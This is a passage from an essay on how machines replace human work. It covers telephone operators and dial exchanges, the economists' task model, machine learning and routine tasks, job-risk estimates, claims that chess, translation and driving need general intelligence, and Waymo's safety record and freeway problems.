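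Employers wanted quick, careful people as telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) quotes a 1946 US Women's Bureau report that lists alertness, legible handwriting, fast and accurate arithmetic, and a temper "not easily ruffled by irritable customers". Some companies gave applicants mental and aptitude tests. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and operators made up around half the workforce of AT&T, the company that ran most of the telephone network.

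Inventors had built a machine for the task by the early 1890s. When a customer dialled a digit, the telephone sent a series of electrical pulses down the line, which moved a switch at the exchange, called a selector, to one of ten positions. The next digit moved another selector, and so on until there was a complete circuit to the other telephone. Each digit reduced the possible lines by a factor of ten, so four digits could pick out any of the 10,000 lines that a typical exchange could serve.

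The dial system also dealt with a problem that was getting worse for human operators. Among 10,000 subscribers there are about 50 million possible pairs, and among 100,000 there are about a hundred times as many. As the number of subscribers grew, operators had more positions to learn, and more calls had to pass through several operators. The dial system needed much more equipment too, but a caller only had to dial one more digit for a tenfold increase in subscribers.

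The machine did not have to understand speech, because callers now did part of the operator's work. They looked up the number and entered it in a form that needed no interpretation, much as shoppers at a self-checkout scan their own groceries. The changeover at an exchange took a few minutes, but AT&T prepared for it for two to three years. Beforehand, it had to get approval from regulators, install the equipment, give every customer a dial telephone, and draw up new numbers and directories.

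The exchange shows that a machine without general intelligence can take over mental work that follows exact rules. If we denied that the work was mental because switches could do it, we would have to call any task mindless as soon as a machine could do it, and no evidence could ever count in favour of the one-task claim. A better objection is that connecting a call has exactly one right result once the number is known, and the caller finds out at once if the result is wrong. Plenty of mental work isn't like that, and the exchange leaves open what happens when nobody can write the rules down.

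### What happened to the operators

National totals hide how many operators the machines replaced, because the number of calls was growing so fast. These are the census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross report:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were white, American-born women aged 16–25 | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69% | 5,700 |
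| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28% | 41,200 |

By 1930 almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials, yet the telephone industry had more operators than ever. The number of operators also kept rising in other industries, where they worked the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and large firms.

To separate the effect of the machines from the growth in calls, Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched to dial service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. In those cities, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the switch.

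The women who lost their jobs were harder to trace, since many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with neighbours of about the same age and family situation who had other jobs.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. Operators over 25 were the worst affected. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, and those with jobs were more often in lower-paid occupations. The effects look smaller because many women would have left the job within ten years anyway, with turnover as high as 40% a year.

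Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier groups had been, and more of them worked as typists and secretaries or in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The adjustment was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. A machine with no intelligence eliminated most of the jobs in a large occupation and did lasting harm to some of the workers, but it didn't reduce the next generation's employment.

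### Paying for prepared surroundings

All three machines needed people to prepare their surroundings, and the tomato harvester also needed them to redesign the crop. The telephone case shows most clearly how the cost of preparation determines where machines replace people.

In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended dial equipment for large cities with several exchanges and advised smaller cities with a single exchange to keep their operators. The switches would have worked just as well in a small town, but there weren't enough calls to justify the expense. In Feigenbaum and Gross's data, a city's population predicts whether and when it switched to dial far better than its wages, schooling or unions do. As the technology improved, smaller places became worth converting, but AT&T didn't finish until 1978.

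Cost per call was only one reason for the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that operators were involved in nearly everything else the company did, so replacing them meant changing those activities too. An employer can therefore have a machine that does the task well and still need years to replace the worker, because the worker's job included dealings with the rest of the firm that nobody had thought of as part of the task.

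Converted exchanges still needed operators. AT&T had expected to do without up to 80% of its operators in large cities. Some of those who remained served customers who didn't have dials yet. Others connected long-distance calls, gave out information and handled emergencies. A caller can dial a local number, but one who doesn't know the number or has an emergency first has to explain the problem to somebody. These calls were harder than the ones that had been automated, so the remaining operators needed more training and experience, and they tended to be older.

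## How economists explain automation without measuring intelligence

AT&T decided one exchange at a time whether switches would connect calls more cheaply than operators. Economists have built a general theory of automation, called the task model, around decisions like this. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace it to work by David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, made it part of a theory of growth. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version now in common use.

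### The task model

In the task model, a firm makes its product by completing many tasks. For a car, these include designing it, buying the parts and welding them together. Workers can do the tasks, and for some of them the firm could instead use capital, meaning machinery or software built for that task. In the version that Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out, the firm gives a task to capital when

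w / ψL > 1 / (ψK × q)

- w is the wage for an hour of work.
- ψL is the number of units of the task that a worker completes in an hour.
- ψK is the number of units that the machine completes in an hour.
- q is the number of machine hours that a dollar buys, so 1/q is the price of one machine hour.

The left side is the cost of one unit when a worker produces it, and the right side is the cost when a machine does.

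Suppose an online shop pays its staff $24 an hour and has three tasks: entering orders in its records, packing boxes and settling complaints.

| Task | Units per worker hour | Cost per unit by hand | Units per machine hour | Price of a machine hour | Cost per unit by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering orders | 60 | $0.40 | 600 | $3 | $0.005 |
| Packing boxes | 30 | $0.80 | 40 | $36 | $0.90 |
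| Settling complaints | 6 | $4.00 | 0 | – | no machine can do it |

The shop automates order entry and keeps people for the rest. The packing machine is faster than a person, but it costs too much. If the wage rises above $27, packing a box by hand costs more than $0.90 and the shop buys the machine, even though the machine hasn't changed. Zeira applied this reasoning to whole countries. Labour-saving machines are profitable only where productivity is high, so rich countries adopt them, poor countries don't, and the gap between them grows. California's tomato growers were in a similar position while they could hire Mexican labourers cheaply.

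The inequality describes the machine only by its speed and price, with no separate term for intelligence. Intelligence could still be necessary, because ψK may depend on it. If settling complaints takes general intelligence, for example, ψK is zero for every machine without it, and the shop will keep its staff at any wage. The model allows for that case but can't be used to identify which tasks it applies to. Restrepo assumes that a machine can be a perfect substitute for a person in a narrowly defined task, such as welding car parts. He notes that the assumption is less suitable for tasks such as serving customers, where some people prefer a human.

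The simple version also assumes that a firm pays the same rate for machine time however little it uses. It therefore leaves out the setup cost that led AT&T to keep operators in small towns. Economists can add an adoption cost, but then the number of repetitions matters again, as in the break-even calculation.

### What the model predicts for workers

When a firm automates a task, the people who did it lose that work, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect. The firm's costs also fall, so it can sell more and may need more people for its remaining tasks. He calls this the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much the machine saves.

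At a wage of $30, the shop's order software cuts the cost of an entry by 99%, while the packing machine cuts the cost of a box by only 10%. Both displace the people who did the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the packing machine "so-so" technologies, which are the most likely to leave workers worse off. In the extreme case Jones and Tonetti describe, a firm switches to the machine exactly when the task costs the same either way, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Large job losses are therefore poor evidence that a machine is impressive, since it can put many people out of work without being much better than they were.

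The model also explains why firms that buy robots can hire more workers, as Armstrong observed, without robots increasing total employment. A firm that cuts its costs takes sales from its competitors, which then need fewer workers. Restrepo says that we should expect the adopting firms to grow, and that we can't infer the effect on total employment from their growth.

Economists have also used this approach to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI made a tenth of all tasks 20% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 2%. He estimated a rise of less than 1% over ten years. He took the savings from early studies of AI at work, and newer models are far more capable than the systems in those studies, so his estimate is more out of date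 than his method.

### Rules that nobody can write down

To use the inequality, economists still needed to know where ψK was zero. For years, many relied on an answer from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They argued that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, which they defined as those a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. By this definition, working out the tax on a complicated estate could be routine, but driving the same way to work every morning was not.

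These economists used the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes punched in cards, as their model for the computer. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of the loom's inventor. Someone has to specify every step of such a program, however long it is.

For many everyday tasks, nobody can state the rules that people follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and driving was one of his examples. Most adults can read a scrawled amount on a cheque, but they can't list the rules they use to tell a badly written 7 from a badly written 1, so programmers can't write those rules into a program. This problem became known as Polanyi's paradox, and Autor later used the name in the title of a paper.

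Autor and colleagues tested their idea on American jobs between 1960 and 1998. Defining a task as routine because a computer does it would have made their argument circular, so they took their measures of each occupation's tasks from a government dictionary of occupations. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. The shift had been small in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers. Autor and colleagues calculated that these changes could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998.

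In a footnote to "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change", Autor, Levy and Murnane call it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a human does to take over the human's task. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, although they couldn't check a signature or chat while counting the money. In another footnote, the economists repeat Simon's point that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. They argued that automation was limited by what programmers could specify, and they said that this limit held "at present".

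### What machine learning changed

Machine learning lets engineers build a program without writing rules for the task. To build one that reads cheques, they collect many images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct answer. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers to guess the digit in each image. A training procedure compares the guess with the answer and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the program can read new images of handwritten digits.

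Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, described machine learning as inferring the rules that people apply without understanding them. On that view, it was right that only routine tasks could be automated, and the newly automated tasks were more routine than they had seemed. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, argues instead that the machine follows its own rules, which needn't resemble the ones people follow. One of his examples is a system trained on 129,450 images to judge from a photograph whether a patch of skin is cancerous. It was about as accurate as dermatologists.

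Susskind's explanation seems better, at least for a task like this. The developers could check the diagnoses against biopsies, so the program could use any pattern in the image that predicted the biopsy result, including patterns no doctor had noticed. If it had only been recovering the doctors' hidden rules, it could hardly have become better than the doctors. But where people's judgements are the only standard, as in deciding whether a joke is funny, Autor's description may still be close to the truth.

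Machine learning also partly reversed which tasks were easy to automate and which were hard. Susskind quotes AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Recognising a face or a spoken word takes less than a second, but hardly anyone can explain how they do it, so the rule-writing theory implied that such tasks were safe from automation. Automating a task with machine learning depended instead on whether engineers could get plenty of examples and some way of scoring the answers.

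Some of Susskind's counterexamples don't involve learning machines. He points out that in 2013 Autor and a co-author listed taking orders and waiting at tables as hard to automate, and that later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. Like a telephone dial, a tablet doesn't understand spoken requests. Customers took over that part of the waiter's work by entering their own orders, and the rest was already routine.

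In the lecture *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, Susskind (2026) concludes that economists should stop trying to draw the boundary of what machines can do and start from the assumption that machines will keep taking on more tasks. Their past attempts to draw it have certainly gone badly. But his assumption doesn't include dates or prices, and an employer needs both to compare the two sides of the inequality.

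### Twenty years of American jobs

If learning machines had changed which tasks employers could automate, the pattern of automated jobs should have changed too. Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for this change in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and 153 other features of the jobs, such as how much they involve repetition. Hanson summarises the study in *Automation*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

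Jobs with higher pay and more workers tended to be more automated, as the break-even calculation suggests. But 25 ordinary job features predicted automation much better, accounting for more than half of the variation. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another, according to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Forecasters' lists of the jobs most vulnerable to new technology matched past automation, but they did not improve the prediction once Scholl and Hanson included the 25 features.

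Education didn't seem to predict automation in an analysis that controlled for pay, employment and the forecasts. Years of schooling are only a rough guide to how much intelligence a job requires. Still, if employers had been automating jobs in order of the intelligence required, education should have been a useful predictor.

The same features predicted automation in 1999 and 2019, but jobs had shifted towards the features that go with automation, enough to raise its expected level by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggests that automating one task makes the tasks next to it easier to automate. For instance, a warehouse that puts barcodes on its boxes for stock-taking has also prepared them for a sorting machine. If he is right, this is Simon's second method again, spread over twenty years and most of the economy without anyone planning it.

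Scholl and Hanson found no significant rise in the average level of automation, which is hard to believe because offices went online during those years. They admit that the experts' standards may have drifted, so that a job rated highly automated in 1999 would have been rated only moderately automated in 2019. If so, automation may have increased greatly. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or employment, though Hanson allows for effects in narrow categories such as jobs that use robots. An average over 832 job types could easily hide a case like that of the telephone operators.

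In May 2025 Hanson added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had made little difference. But the study mostly covers a period when few employers had machine learning systems that could do much of their work. It is good evidence about how automation proceeded in that period, but less so about what broadly trained models will do.

### 47% or 9%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, over perhaps a decade or two. This became the most famous estimate in the field. They first held a workshop where machine-learning researchers marked 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to those answers, using nine measures of abilities they expected machines to lack, including dexterity, originality and persuasion. They applied the model to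 702 occupations and counted every job in an occupation as high-risk if that occupation's probability of automation was above 70%.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017), in *Revisiting the risk of automation*, started from the same judgements but used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did. They estimated that 38% of American jobs were at high risk when they treated everyone in an occupation alike, but 9% when they accounted for differences between workers in the same occupation.

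Bookkeeping clerks show why the estimates are so far apart. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% chance of automation, but in the survey only about a quarter of these clerks did their work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Most also spend time on tasks the job title doesn't suggest, such as asking colleagues what an unexplained payment was for.

The 70% cut-off makes the difference larger. Suppose 100 clerks have an average risk of 80%. An analyst who looks only at the occupation counts all 100 as high-risk. But if half of them have a risk of 95% and the other half 65%, only 50 are above the cut-off. Looking at individuals can also raise the count, since an occupation with an average risk of 60% may contain some people above 70%. The count fell here because many workers in the riskiest occupations reported tasks that the model associated with lower risk.

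Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, reports that he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them. They found no occupation in which it could do every task.

The 47% and 9% figures are now mainly of historical interest. Both rely on researchers' judgments about 70 occupations in the early 2010s, so Arntz and colleagues corrected the unit of analysis but kept any errors about what machines could do. Neither figure was a forecast of unemployment. An employer can also cut staff without automating anyone's whole job, as the supermarkets did.

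Later work supports studying tasks rather than whole occupations. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, found that most of the change in people's work between 2005 and 2015 happened within occupations, not through movement between them. Freund and Mann also read the historical record as showing that automation changes the tasks in a job long before it eliminates the job. Estimates that give each occupation a single probability of automation miss most of these changes within jobs.

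### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks too many people are trying to build machines that do what humans already do. He calls this goal "human-like" AI because "human-level" wrongly suggests that intelligence has only one dimension. He notes that chimpanzees outperform humans at some kinds of short-term memory.

He contrasts automation with augmentation, in which a machine lets a person do something new or do much more. A worker with a bulldozer is worth more to an employer than one with a shovel. If human-like machines replace workers instead, the workers lose their wages and bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Without power, they cannot change the arrangement. He named this trap after the Turing test.

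According to Brynjolfsson, researchers, managers and governments all tend to favour machines that do what people already do. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know from humans that such abilities are possible. Managers can swap a machine into an existing task without redesigning the business, and can easily measure the result. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, which encourages firms to replace workers. If two American firms each make $1 billion in profit and only one employs a thousand people, that firm generates far more tax.

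He argues that the trap is also wasteful. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from things the ancient Greeks didn't make.

The argument about waste is stronger than the argument that being humanlike leads machines to replace workers. AT&T's switches replaced operators effectively, although they were nothing like them. In the task model, a machine competes with a worker through the cost of its output, regardless of how it works internally. Augmentation can also displace workers, because one driver with a bulldozer does the work of many people with shovels. Brynjolfsson accepts that most technologies both replace and augment workers to some extent, and that the outcome depends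 on how firms use them.

A machine's likeness to a human may still matter because it can lower setup costs. If a machine can do a task exactly as a person did it, the firm doesn't need new telephone dials and directories, or a new kind of tomato. It can leave everything else as it was, which Brynjolfsson says is what managers want. If human-like AI does encourage firms to replace workers, lower setup costs are probably the main reason, and the effect would be greatest for tasks done too rarely to have justified a machine of their own.

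### What a list of tasks leaves out

All these studies depend on somebody having divided work into tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, distinguish a task from a skill, which is a worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. A task list describes only the tasks, as a person does them, without describing whatever lets one person do them all.

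A packer in the online shop might notice that a box is going to an address from yesterday's complaint and stop to ask whether the customer still wants it. She is using what she knows from one task while doing another. No list of the shop's tasks would include "connect things that seem unrelated". A packing machine and a complaints program would send the box even if each were excellent at its own work.

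Brundage (2015) makes the same point about machines in *Modeling Progress in AI*. One system may be good at language and another at perception, but that doesn't mean anyone can combine them to do a customer service job that needs both. He cites Autor's observation that workers often provide several services at once, such as bringing food and being good company. Nakamura and Zeira instead treat each task as a separate job. They call this a reasonable simplification, though they mention that a taxi driver also makes commitments to passengers and collects fares.

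An economist could reply that coordinating the work is another task, with its own ψL and ψK. That would fix the model if we could describe the task well enough to estimate those numbers, but people mostly discover this kind of work after a machine has failed to do it.

Task lists can also make automation look harder than it is, because they include steps that are needed only when a person does the work. A list of a tomato picker's tasks in 1950 would have included judging which fruits on the plant were ripe. Growers bought Hanna and Lorenzen's harvester even though it did not judge ripeness.

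## Chess, translation and driving: tasks said to need general intelligence

AI researchers have claimed that some tasks, including playing chess, translating and driving, take the whole of human intelligence. They call such a task AI-complete, meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could do it. Hardly anyone has claimed this about connecting telephone calls. If a machine without general intelligence plays chess, translates or drives well, it is therefore stronger evidence for the one-task claim than a telephone exchange is.

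### What "AI-complete" means

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computing. NP is a class of problems whose answers are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. For example, a school timetable is quick to check for clashes but may take a very long time to draw up. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly converted into it. A fast method for solving one NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

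Erik Mueller wrote in his 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others. The forum LessWrong similarly defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution would amount to creating AGI, but notes that people mostly use the term to say that a problem is hard.

Mathematicians have proved that many problems are NP-complete. Nobody has a comparable proof for AI-completeness, because a proof needs an exact definition of the problems in the class, and a good translation is harder to define than a clash in a timetable. In 2012, Yampolskiy proposed defining an AI problem as one a person could solve, and an AI-complete problem as one that every other AI problem could quickly be turned into. He argued that the Turing test is AI-complete because the judge can ask about anything. But what a person can solve depends on the person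 and the time they have, so the class has no exact boundary.

To show that translation is AI-complete, someone would also have to turn all other problems into translation problems. This is possible in contrived cases. Suppose a story describes a chess position, says that Anna and Paul play perfectly from there, and ends with "The winner went home." French has different words for a male and a female winner, so the translator has to work out who wins. But hardly any real text is like this. Similarly, timetabling is NP-complete, which makes it hard in the worst case, but schools draw up timetables every year. Even with a proof that translation is AI-complete, an employer wouldn't know how often the hard cases come up.

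Mueller's version can be tested, because it predicts that a machine that can do one AI-complete task can also do the others.

### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

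Simon and Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The best programs of 1968 were well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Deep Blue won mainly by search. A chess program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It scores each final position on things like the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will always choose the move that is best for itself.

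The difficulty in chess is the number of positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking d turns ahead produces 35^d positions. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, so looking six turns ahead, which produces 1.8 billion positions, would take it about nine seconds. Looking twelve turns ahead would have taken it more than 500 years.

Programs avoid most of this work by abandoning bad moves early. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that one reply to another move would lose the queen. It needn't examine the other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. If the program always examines the best moves first, this reduces the number of positions in a search of d turns to about 2 × 35^(d/2). For twelve turns that is 3.7 billion positions, which take 18 seconds to search. No program orders its moves that well, but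 Deep Blue usually searched about twelve turns ahead, and further when there were checks and captures to follow.

A grandmaster looks at a tiny fraction of the positions Deep Blue examined and relies on judgement to choose them. Deep Blue needed some chess judgement too, in its scoring and its stored opening moves, but that came from IBM's engineers and the grandmasters they hired. The machine couldn't play draughts or talk about poetry, and an IBM employee had to sit opposite Kasparov and move its pieces. Chess was not AI-complete, since Deep Blue could play it without these other abilities.

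Chess engines did not put the champions out of work either, because spectators and sponsors pay to see people play each other. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, even though a phone could already beat any human. Engines did take over much of the analysis that players' assistants used to do, and tournaments stopped adjourning games overnight in the 1990s, partly because players could have consulted a computer before resuming.

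### The box was in the pen

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to work full-time on machine translation. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) listed what a good translator of novels needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and culture. By 1960, he thought that a machine would fail even on a children's story. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

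"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have a different word for each. Any reader of English knows at once that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected the surrounding words to settle which meaning a word has. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. Nothing in the story mentions size, but the reader already knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A rule based on neighbouring words, such as "near 'inkstand', a pen is for writing", works for "the pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "the inkstand was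 in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He thought this absurd because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that couldn't list everything people know. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

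Bar-Hillel still wanted people to use translation machines, with a human "post-editor" to correct the output. He complained that researchers were holding out for full automation because they thought they had nearly achieved it. A program might reduce the possible versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, which looks like most of the job, but he argued that the rest would take many times more effort and that a few per cent could never be automated. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified translator's work, even for scientific texts.

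### How machines came to understand the pen

For more than fifty years, machine translation developed much as Bar-Hillel had expected. Google Translate, which switched in 2016 to a neural network trained on translated texts, was very useful and made the sort of mistake he described. In 2018 Hofstadter gave it an English sentence about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". It translated this into French as "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the distinction because "sa" can mean either "his" or "her". A human translator would have noticed that the sentence no longer made its point.

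By then, researchers had designed the Winograd Schema Challenge to test the same kind of knowledge. They named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd and modelled it on a pair of sentences he published in 1972. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The machine has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Someone translating the sentence into French has to answer the same question to choose the right pronoun, because "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, several systems scored above 90%. Ernest Davis, who had helped design the test, co-wrote a paper about this progress called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

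Those systems were language models, which their developers first trained to predict missing words in a huge variety of text, and then on problems similar to the test. Predicting words in stories, adverts and repair manuals is easier for a model that has learned which objects fit inside which, so training favours that knowledge even though developers don't specifically aim for it. Current large language models translate the sentence about the pen correctly. This is weak evidence on its own, because the example is famous and they have probably seen it discussed, but they also handle new sentences with the same difficulty.

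Bar-Hillel was largely right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that programs could not do it. The models that solved his problem have something that works like this knowledge, and they can infer facts that nobody stored. They extracted from text a rough version of the encyclopedia he thought a program would need, and the same training enabled them to summarise contracts and write software. Deep Blue's search was useless outside chess, but nobody has found a similarly narrow method for translating the ambiguous sentences he described.

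This doesn't make translation AI-complete in Mueller's sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was a good translator, but when asked directly it solved fewer than one in ten of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which most people find easy. Newer models do far better on the puzzles, but models became good translators first, without gaining the rest of human ability. Translation seems to have required a broad range of abilities, though not as broad as a human's.

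### What happened to translators

Machines were replacing translators before they could translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 47% estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local US labour markets in *Lost in Translation* (2025). For each percentage-point rise in Google Translate use, growth in translators' employment fell by about 0.7 percentage points. They estimate that without it, about 28,000 more translation jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023.

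For nearly all of that period, the software could only translate. Fully automatic high-quality translation needed broader abilities, but the software could still replace some translators because many customers only want to know roughly what a text says, and because a post-editor can correct a draft faster than a translator can write one.

Broadly trained models seem to be taking the automation of translation further. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that the fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50 because of technology. The fund is a single employer with an unusually large amount of formal, repetitive text. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected slight growth in the occupation over ten years, though its figure includes interpreters, who work with speech and often in person.

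Bar-Hillel also warned that post-editors, who check machine translations, could miss some errors. A Russian word may almost always have the same English meaning in chemistry papers, so a program that always uses that meaning will nearly always be right. When the word means something else, the program produces a sensible but wrong sentence, and a post-editor who sees only the English can't tell. Better programs make this problem worse in one respect, because their rare mistakes are in fluent prose.

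### Driving

Levy and Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine-task theory, wrote in 2004 that it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Five years later, Google started the self-driving car project that is now Waymo. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had been promising driverless cars since 2016, said in 2022 that solving self-driving meant solving AI for the real world.

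A Waymo car combines several methods:

1. Sensors measure the surroundings. The company's Jaguar cars have 29 cameras, as well as radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.
2. The car compares the measurements with a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand, showing lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. This tells it where it is to within centimetres.
3. Learned models identify the vehicles and people nearby, predict where they will go, and propose a path. A separate system checks that the path is safe.
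4. If the car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote worker, who sees the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. The car still does the steering and braking.

The map is another example of preparing the surroundings for the machine. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's safety data limited because its cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Waymo's learned models are mostly specific to driving, but in December 2025 the company described a component for interpreting rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road, that it had trained using Google's broadly trained model Gemini.

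Waymo's system is also a very safe driver on city streets. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. People driving the same distance in the same areas would have had an estimated 3.77 per million miles, or more than 1,000 in total, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. At intersections, where Levy and Murnane's left turn takes place, its cars were involved in 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. The smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, at 48%.

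Waymo did this analysis itself, and it had to raise the human figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people don't report. An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. After removing incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, the researchers found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. According to the study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did.

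These figures are weaker evidence about intelligence than they seem. As IIHS's president noted, human drivers can be drunk, sleepy or distracted. Most drivers who crash know what a red light means. A machine that always pays attention can have far fewer crashes than people while understanding much less of what it sees.

### Cones on the freeway

Waymo's cars began taking the public on freeways in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). Six months later the company stopped the freeway rides because its cars were handling construction zones badly, even though freeways, with no pedestrians or junctions, look easier than city streets. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in four southern cities, where its cars had been driving into floodwater, according to SFist (2026). In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside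 self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, one passenger said his car went through a line of cones and then sped up while a highway patrol car chased it.

Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars and later resumed freeway service. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

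Waymo said that there was no collision on Route 101 and that nobody was hurt. Its crash statistics don't show whether the ban was reasonable, because the figures for human drivers used as a comparison exclude freeways. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a car drives through a work zone and happens to hit no one.

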